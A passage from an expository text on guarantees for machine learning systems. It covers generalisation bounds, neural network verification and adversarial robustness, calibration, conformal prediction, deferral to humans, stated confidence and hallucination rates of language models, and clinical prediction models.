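The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof of the Occam bound works because short strings are scarce, so any small set of hypotheses would do, however complicated they are. Shalizi's example numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m raised to the power mᵐ, where m is a prime no larger than the number of cases. Most of these rules are enormously long programs. But with 10,000 cases there are only 1,229 such primes, so 11 bits are enough to identify a rule, and the margin is 2.3 points.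 A good bound is therefore not evidence that a rule is simple or that it describes the real cause of a disease.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A network's weights are real numbers, and writing one down exactly could take infinitely many bits. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid this by working with distributions over hypotheses. The developer chooses a distribution P before seeing the data and another, Q, afterwards. The guarantee covers a randomised system that draws a new hypothesis from Q for each case. In a simplified form of the theorem that Langford proves, its true error exceeds its average training error by at most

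√((KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over hypotheses drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and large when Q concentrates on hypotheses that P made improbable.

If Q puts all its probability on one 200-bit hypothesis, the divergence is 200 ln 2 and the result is almost the Occam bound, with a margin of 8.7 points instead of 8.4. The method becomes useful when many nearby settings of the weights work about equally well. Q can then spread over all of them, which reduces the divergence because each weight no longer has to be specified precisely. However, the bound applies to the randomised system, while a hospital would normally deploy one fixed network.

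For large networks, most such bounds have been vacuous, meaning that they allow an error rate of 100%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this largely to the number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 4 billion bits to describe, and the Occam bound would need about 139 billion independent cases to reduce the margin to 10 percentage points.

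Recent work gets useful bounds by finding shorter descriptions of models. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the original language model as given and encodes only the change that further training makes to its parameters. The resulting bound is valid only if the original model had not already learned from the cases used in the bound, which can be hard to confirm for a model trained on much of the internet.

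*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model by its training instead of its parameters. A "student" model generates candidate training texts, and a "teacher" model trained on real data selects which one the student learns from. The description records only these selections, which are enough for anyone with the same starting model and random numbers to rebuild the student. Each selection takes few bits when the two models make nearly the same predictions. For language models trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, the description came to roughly 1 bit per parameter, and this ratio fell as the models grew.

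The corresponding bound on the average loss per token is

training loss + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where C is approximately the description length divided by the number of training tokens, in units of 1/ln 2 bits, V is the number of distinct tokens and Σ measures how much the loss varies. At 1 bit per parameter C is about 0.035, and at 4 bits it is 0.139. With the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the term C ln V falls from 1.5 to 0.38. For models of up to about a billion parameters, the resulting bound beat one based on 4-bit compression, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that this compression did no damage.

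This helps explain why large models work on new text, but it is far from an accuracy claim. The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher or other models trained in the ordinary way, and it concerns how well the student predicts the next token, not whether its answers are right. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) comes closer to an accuracy claim by bounding the errors of models that grade other models' output, again without held-out data. Where a developer can get a few thousand fresh labelled cases, a held-out test is still simpler and usually gives a tighter bound, and that bound does not depend on the number of parameters.

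### Average accuracy under attack

All these bounds assume that future cases are drawn independently from the same source as the training cases. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. Conformal guarantees, which apply to sets of answers, depend on a similar assumption.

The probability of failure is p = Σ P(x) · F(x), where P(x) is the probability of input x and F(x) is the probability that the system fails on x. An attacker who chooses the inputs controls P, so a bound on p that assumes a different P no longer applies. If a system fails on one input in a million and an attacker can find that input and submit it every time, the system fails every time.

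Such inputs are often easy to find. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove or refute statements about networks. One set of tasks involved three networks that recognise German traffic signs with accuracies of 96%, 95% and 82%. In each task, verifiers had to determine whether changing the pixels of a photograph by at most a set amount, between 1 and 15 brightness levels, could alter the network's answer. The best verifier found such a change in 36 of 45 tasks. In the other nine, no verifier could prove that no such change existed.

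Certified accuracy is a better measure here. It is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give it for networks trained specifically to resist such changes, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object:

| Permitted change per pixel value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
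|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels out of 255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2 levels out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8 levels out of 255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8 levels out of 255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

In both pairs, the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy. Its lower certified accuracy may reflect the limits of the verifier. If every undecided image were in fact robust to changes of 2 levels, the wide network would be robust on 74.6% of the images and the standard one on 72.6%. Resistance to larger changes also comes with lower ordinary accuracy, and the networks trained for 8 levels misclassify more than 40% of unaltered photographs.

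### Proving a property of a network

Verifiers can prove a statement about infinitely many inputs because many networks are built from simple pieces. Each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs receive positive numbers, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value over a range of inputs is easy to compute.

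Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 2 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x is at least 0, the output is x, which is at most 2. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 2. Checking a network with 300 ReLUs this way could require 2³⁰⁰ cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that skips most of these cases. The program searches for an input that violates the property. It temporarily allows some ReLU equations to be wrong, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same ReLU has needed five repairs. It also computes limits on each unit's value, which often show that a ReLU is always on or always off. After the program had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, these limits were often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off. If no case contains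 a violating input, the property is proved. The problem is NP-complete, so the running time can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that took up less than 3 megabytes, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network uses five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, to score five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a fault between the simulated points.

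Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took 4.6 days of computing, and the program ran out of time on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, confirming a discrepancy seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

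Verifiers have since improved greatly. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task, proving 139 properties and refuting 47. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. It did less well on vision transformers, a newer design, proving 123 of 200 properties for two deliberately small ones with two or three layers.

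Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, on tasks whose designers had hidden counterexamples in the networks. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. This perfect score is weak evidence that the proofs are correct, because the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, and the designers of the transformer tasks had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT had ten incorrect results on other tasks. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

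Rounding can also mean that a proof does not hold for the network as it runs. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every step. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding error do not guarantee a correct result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) therefore uses 912 pieces of network code to test whether tools can verify the code that actually runs.

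### Randomised smoothing

Exact verifiers have to analyse every layer of a network. Randomised smoothing only needs to run it, so the method works on much larger networks. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_a be the probability of the most frequent answer under this noise and p_b that of the runner-up. As *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) sets out, g gives the same answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

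R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Setting p_b to its highest possible value, 1 − p_a, gives the simpler and more conservative radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_a).

The simpler formula has a geometric explanation. Moving an image also moves its cloud of noisy copies. The winning answer's share of the cloud falls most when a flat boundary separates that answer from all others and the image moves straight towards it. If a share p_a of the cloud starts on the winning side, that boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_a) from the centre of the cloud, so the winning answer keeps its majority as long as the image moves less than that distance.

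Suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f answers "pedestrian" for 940 of 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph. The exact confidence interval for p_a then starts at 92.3%. Φ⁻¹(0.923) is 1.43, so R is about 0.71. This certificate holds with 97.5% confidence over the random noise. Even if all 1,000 copies had received the same answer, R would have been only 1.34, because the lower bound on p_a at the same confidence level would have been 99.6%.

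A radius of 0.71 covers only tiny changes when they are spread evenly across a photograph. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes all of them equally leaves the certified region once each has moved by about half a brightness level out of 255, too little for anyone to see. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, when no other certified defence was feasible on photographs of that size.

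The certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to measure the size of the region around a successful attack that receives the same wrong answer. The certificate also applies to g, not f, so a carmaker would have to run the network many times for every image.

### From a proved property to safety

The changes that verifiers can handle are often much smaller than those a system encounters in use. One set of competition tasks tests whether a robot's vision network keeps its answer when the camera moves. The best verifiers proved this for 93 of 100 tasks and refuted it for six, but the movements were on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes a similar limit for smoothing,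 whose usual form certifies only ball-shaped regions around an input. Fog or a tilted camera can move an image far outside such a region even when a person would still recognise the same street.

Someone also has to write the property, and may write the wrong one. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks. The developers decided the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. Proofs about generated programs have the same problem, because the specification may be wrong.

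The opposite mistake, treating proof of these properties as proof that the system prevents collisions, is more dangerous. Most ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision results from a sequence of them, each of which changes the aircraft's positions and so the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this whole loop. They divided the possible states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions to see which starting states could lead to one. Where they could not prove safety, they used smaller cells, until they found encounters in which the original networks steered the aircraft into a collision.

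## Confidence scores for single predictions

A test score averages over many cases, but a doctor reading a scan has one patient and must decide whether to rely on the program's answer or check it. Suppose one scan in ten is blurred, and a program is right on 98% of the sharp scans but only 58% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is 94%, which understates its accuracy for most patients and greatly overstates it for the rest. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example from driving, where a car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake when its network can't confidently tell if an obstacle is ahead. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score to every answer, but users can treat the score as a probability only if it is calibrated.

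### Measuring calibration

Let Ŷ be the system's answer, Y the right answer and P̂ the confidence score. The system is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of cases, because few cases share exactly the same score. Analysts instead group cases with similar scores into bins and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the score. The points for a calibrated system lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

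ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share right in bin b − mean score in bin b|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

| Scores in the bin | Cases | Mean score | Share right | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.08. If the analyst merges the lower two bins, the merged bin has a mean score of 0.72 and 70% right answers, and the ECE falls to 0.04. The low scores were too low and the middle ones too high, so merging them hides both errors. Splitting a bin can raise the ECE. Suppose half the cases in the top bin have a mean score of 0.93 and are 96% right, while the other half have a mean score of 0.99 and are 84% right. Splitting the top bin into these halves gives four bins and an ECE of 0.095.

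With very narrow bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) measures mostly noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives every case a score close to 0.8, and each case has its own bin. The gap between score and outcome is about 0.2 for the 80% of cases it gets right and about 0.8 for the 20% it gets wrong, so the ECE is about 0.32. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins and cases.

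The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence score and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so exaggerating never improves the expected result. The Brier score also improves when a program's confidence scores separate easy cases from hard ones. In the example of sharp and blurred scans, a program that gave every patient a score of 0.94 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the doctor decide which scans to check. Its Brier score would be 0.056, compared with 0.042 for a program that gave sharp scans 0.98 and blurred ones 0.58.

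### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues drew wide attention to calibration in 2017 by showing that newer, more accurate networks were often worse calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. They attributed this to training, because a large network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse.

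The correction they recommend, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number. A network computes a value z_k for each possible answer k and converts these values into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides them by a constant T:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

If two answers have values of 4 and 0, the preferred answer gets a probability of 98% at T = 1 and 88% at T = 2. The developer chooses the T that gives the best probabilities on held-out cases. Changing T doesn't change the order of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the large network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters fitted the held-out cases too closely and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

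Temperature scaling can't correct every pattern of errors. In the three-bin example, a higher T would lower the excessive scores at the top, but it would also lower those in the bottom bin, which are already too low.

### Confidence that language models state

Companies that sell language models often withhold the probabilities the models compute for each word, so researchers ask the models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. For models trained on human feedback, these stated percentages can be more reliable than the underlying probabilities, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

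The confidence scores that large language models state still tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Average stated confidence was 88%, while accuracy was 79%. Stated confidence changed less with difficulty than accuracy did. Nearly all the models were underconfident on school-level science questions. In a harder task, the models were given a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated the chance that the guess was within one year. The average stated chance was 34%, but the true figure, based on US life tables, was 9.6%. Good calibration on one mix of questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. On the life-expectancy questions, models trained to reason step by step had an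 average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. The paper emphasises that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference between those two models that disappears at three decimal places. The poor scores at the bottom are stronger evidence that reasonable accuracy can come with bad calibration.

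The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was much larger in a test on research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) excludes 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the other 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% every time.

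The scores still helped to rank the problems. The model settled four of the 17 problems it scored at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. This evidence is weak, because there were only nine successes and some of the problems were closely linked. If the ranking holds up, a mathematician could use the scores to choose which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model will settle.

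### Conformal prediction

Recalibration makes confidence scores more accurate but guarantees nothing about them. Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one, a frequency called coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. This version works with any trained system and needs calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training.

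Suppose a program sorts photographs of skin into "mole", "melanoma" and "other", and a clinic wants coverage of 80%, which allows a miss rate α of 20%.

1. Run the program on n calibration cases. For each case, subtract the probability that the program gave to the right diagnosis from 1. The result, here called the misfit, is large when the program was badly wrong. Suppose nine cases have misfits of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
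2. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up. Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the k-th smallest misfit as the threshold. Here it is 0.60.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a misfit of at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

If the program gives 93% to "mole", the patient's set contains only that diagnosis. If it gives 48% to "mole", 42% to "melanoma" and 10% to "other", the set contains "mole" and "melanoma".

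The proof assumes only that the nine calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. If there are no ties, the misfit of the new patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, so the probability is 8/10. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

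The argument applies to any program, whatever its quality and however it was built, including a logistic regression, a neural network or an evolved formula. A poor program produces large sets. If its probabilities were random noise, each set would be a random selection of diagnoses, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over patients. With nine calibration cases, a clinic's actual coverage has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across calibration samples. With 1,000 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about one point. The guarantee also no longer holds if new patients differ from the calibration cases. In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) report that prediction sets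 built for 95% coverage contained the right grade for only 75% of severe cases in photographs from another clinic.

### Good average coverage, poor coverage of a rare disease

Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right for more than 95% of older patients.

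Patients with rare diseases are especially at risk of getting prediction sets that omit the right diagnosis. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of healthy patients and 52% of ill ones. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 52% = 90%. If only 1% were ill, the sets could miss every ill patient and still reach 90% overall by being right for 91% of healthy ones. A guarantee of 90% average coverage can hold even if the sets miss every patient with a disease that affects fewer than one in ten.

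Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, found this pattern in drug research. One of their classifiers predicted whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain, which 23% of the molecules in the data could not do. At a 90% target, overall coverage was 90.2%, but it was 98.1% for molecules that could pass and 64.8% for those that could not. In another dataset, 8% of compounds had failed clinical trials for toxicity, and coverage of these compounds was 4.2%. Poor calibration does not explain these results, since the classifiers tested on the blood–brain data had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

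The same effect occurs in medical image classification. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested prediction sets for seven skin conditions. The sets met their overall coverage target but covered melanoma too rarely and ordinary moles more often than necessary. On images of oral cancer, *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026) reports 80.3% coverage overall but 58.8% for a minority class, with a target of 80%.

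The usual remedy is a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so that "melanoma" enters a set if its misfit is low by the standard of past melanoma cases. In the blood–brain example, this raised minority coverage to 90.3% and the average set size from 1.05 to 1.26 answers. For the toxic compounds, coverage rose to 94.6%, but the average set then contained 1.75 of the two possible answers, so at least three quarters of the compounds got the uninformative answer "toxic or not toxic".

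Separate thresholds also need enough cases of each kind. By the ranking argument, even setting the threshold at the largest misfit among n cases gives coverage of only n/(n + 1), so a 95% guarantee takes at least 19 cases. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of the biological signs of Alzheimer's disease. For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk, a separate threshold gave 58% coverage at a 95% target, because the calibration samples contained so few of them. The threshold for the whole population gave 96%. More patients would fix the separate threshold. A common threshold can also fail if the program's largest errors are worse in one group than in the population, and more data won't fix that. Zhong and colleagues found that a standard method under-covered the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of patient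 group, model and target.

### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each patient

A patient might reasonably want a set with 90% coverage for people exactly like them. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that rules this out for numerical predictions, such as a fall in blood pressure. If a method guarantees coverage at almost every input, whatever the population, its intervals must have infinite average length at almost every input too specific to recur. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that also applies to diagnoses, in which every possible answer must appear in every patient's set with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 candidate diagnoses and a 90% guarantee, the average set would contain at least 900 of them.

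This is because a finite sample can't rule out an exception around one patient. For a patient with measurements x and any diagnosis y, however absurd, we can imagine a second population identical to the real one, except that everyone in a tiny region around x has y. If the region is small enough, the sample will almost certainly contain nobody from it, so the data will look the same in both populations. In the second population, the guarantee requires the patient's set to include y at least 90% of the time. Since the method receives the same data in the real population, it must include y almost as often there.

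An analyst can avoid this result by assuming that similar patients have similar risks, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Weakening the coverage requirement helps little. Suppose a clinic wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients, without naming the groups. A method with 99.5% overall coverage would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell within one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, so its prediction sets will usually be very large. It is more practical to name a few important groups in advance and collect enough cases from each.

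*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) proves that if an interval for a person's own probability of disease must be valid for every population, it can't become arbitrarily narrow, however much data there is. Even when a program's confidence scores are well calibrated, the claim that a score is right for a particular patient is still an assumption.

### Leaving cases to a person

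Some developers let a program decide alone whenever its conformal set contains a single answer. Mehrtens and colleagues object that coverage doesn't guarantee that those answers are accurate. In a test for one disease, a method could reach 90% coverage by returning "ill or healthy" for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the rest. Single-answer sets are usually more accurate than this, but only because the program's underlying scores are informative.

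A more direct approach is to set a threshold on the confidence score and refer every case below it to a person. The 1,000 predictions in the three-bin example give these results:

| Lowest score accepted | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 140 | 17.5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 50 | 10% |

The error rates are estimates. For 50 errors in 500 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval is 7.5% to 13.0%. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the accuracy they could guarantee eventually fell as they rejected more cases, because too few remained for a precise estimate. Choosing the threshold that looks best and estimating its error rate on the same cases also tends to make the estimate too low, as it does when choosing the best of many models.

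The table leaves out what happens to the referred cases. For this reason, *READY or Not* (2026) argues that an abstention rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, and that assessors also have to test the human review. Cases that are hard for the program may also be hard for people. Suppose the program answers the 500 cases with scores above 0.9 and doctors take the other 500, on which the program would have made 150 errors. If the doctors would err on 5% of the cases the program answers and 35% of those it refers, their average error rate on all cases is 20%, but they make 175 errors on the referred cases and the total is 225. A planner who applied the 20% average to the referred cases might expect only 100 errors from the doctors and 150 in total. The combined error rate of 22.5% is worse than the 20% that either the program or the doctors would achieve alone. If the doctors instead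 took the cases with scores above 0.9 and the program answered the rest, the rate would be 17.5%.

Referring a case to a person reduces errors only if the person makes errors less often on such cases than the program does. Methods for "learning to defer" therefore model the person's errors as well as the program's, an approach that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces to work published in 2018 and 2020. These methods need data on how people perform on the difficult cases under realistic conditions. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that experts may disagree about a case and that a hurried correction may be wrong. Abstention can also be unfair. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a program may refer some groups much more often than others, and that an institution could use uncertainty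 as a pretext for not serving people it prefers to avoid.

### When language models guess

A language model can also abstain by answering "I don't know". *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from abstaining based on a score threshold, which the user can change at any time. The model learns to say "I don't know" in training, and models differ widely in how often they do it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures a model's "hallucination rate" with difficult factual questions that the model may decline to answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in late 2026, the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the rate leaves out correct answers, it differs from the error rate over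 all questions, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Other measures share the name. Fortune (2026) reported that the "hallucination rate" OpenAI published for its Astra model changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day.

The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test came out in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

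Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that it answered 22% of the questions wrongly, or about 70% of those it didn't get right. Carbon's published figures imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on fewer than 5%. On these figures, Fable 5.1 is preferable only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

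## Classical statistical models compared with machine learning and evolved formulas

Many of the risk calculators that doctors use are logistic regressions with about a dozen parameters, while language models have billions. Older methods have a reputation for being more dependable, which can mean that they are more accurate on average, give better-calibrated probabilities, change less when refitted to new data, need data from fewer patients, or let analysts compute how uncertain their results are. A method can do well on some of these and badly on others.

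### Accuracy in clinical prediction

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, found 71 clinical studies from January 2016 to August 2017 that had built both a logistic regression and a machine learning model to predict a yes-or-no outcome. The most common machine learning methods were classification trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions; random forests, which average many such trees; neural networks; and support vector machines, which find the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin.

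Of these studies, 58 provided 282 comparisons of AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Because an AUROC can't exceed 1, the reviewers converted each value A to its logit, ln(A/(1 − A)), before averaging the differences. They rated a comparison at high risk of bias if its validation procedure was flawed or unclear, or if the methods differed in variable selection, treatment of continuous measurements, available inputs, or correction for rare outcomes. The last column of the table converts the results back to the AUROC scale for a logistic regression with an AUROC of 0.75.

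| Comparisons | Number | Advantage of machine learning in logit(AUROC), with 95% interval | Machine learning's AUROC if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 |
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 |

Validation was unclear or potentially biased in 48 of the 71 studies, often because researchers had tuned a model or selected its inputs using all the data, including the test cases. This leakage probably helps flexible methods more, which would explain the pattern in the table. But the low-risk and high-risk comparisons mostly come from different studies, which may also have addressed different problems. The interval for the low-risk group includes differences of three or four points of AUROC in either direction.

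The comparison may even have been unfair to regression, since only seven studies checked whether an input had a nonlinear effect in the logistic model. The review excluded images, signals and other data with very many measurements. Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning does best when the signal is strong relative to the noise, as in handwriting recognition, and that clinical outcomes are often too noisy for it to gain much.

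Later reviews are consistent with this but add little precision. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients won't benefit from clot removal. Regression models had a mean AUROC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine learning models had a mean of 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The wider range for machine learning probably reflects small samples and overfitting. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers a complication of stomach cancer surgery, machine learning had a higher AUROC than regression, 0.846 against 0.775. However, the comparison included only two machine learning models and four regressions, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

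Careless methods also affect classical statistical models. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* cites a review of models in pregnancy care that judged most to be at high risk of bias, with a negligible difference between classical and machine learning models.

### Calibration and the amount of data needed

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk leaves it unchanged. Of the 71 studies that Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed, 56 did not address calibration, so the review can't show whether classical statistical models or machine learning models give better probabilities.

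Ordinary logistic regression is calibrated in a limited sense on the patients used to fit it. The standard fitting method chooses coefficients such that

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σ xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 for every input j

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the outcome and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the predicted risk and xᵢⱼ is the patient's value of input j. By the first equation, the average predicted risk equals the observed rate. If input j is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the second equation makes the same true among smokers. Neither equation has to hold for new patients. When there are few events, the fitted coefficients tend to be too large, which makes high risks too high and low risks too low.

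Developers can also ruin the calibration of any model by "balancing" the data. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a developer discards healthy patients until the two groups are equal in size. This multiplies the odds of disease by nine, so a patient whose true risk is 10% gets a prediction of about 50%. The ranking of patients hardly changes, so the AUROC doesn't reveal the miscalibration. Researchers in 21 of the reviewed studies applied some correction for unequal groups.

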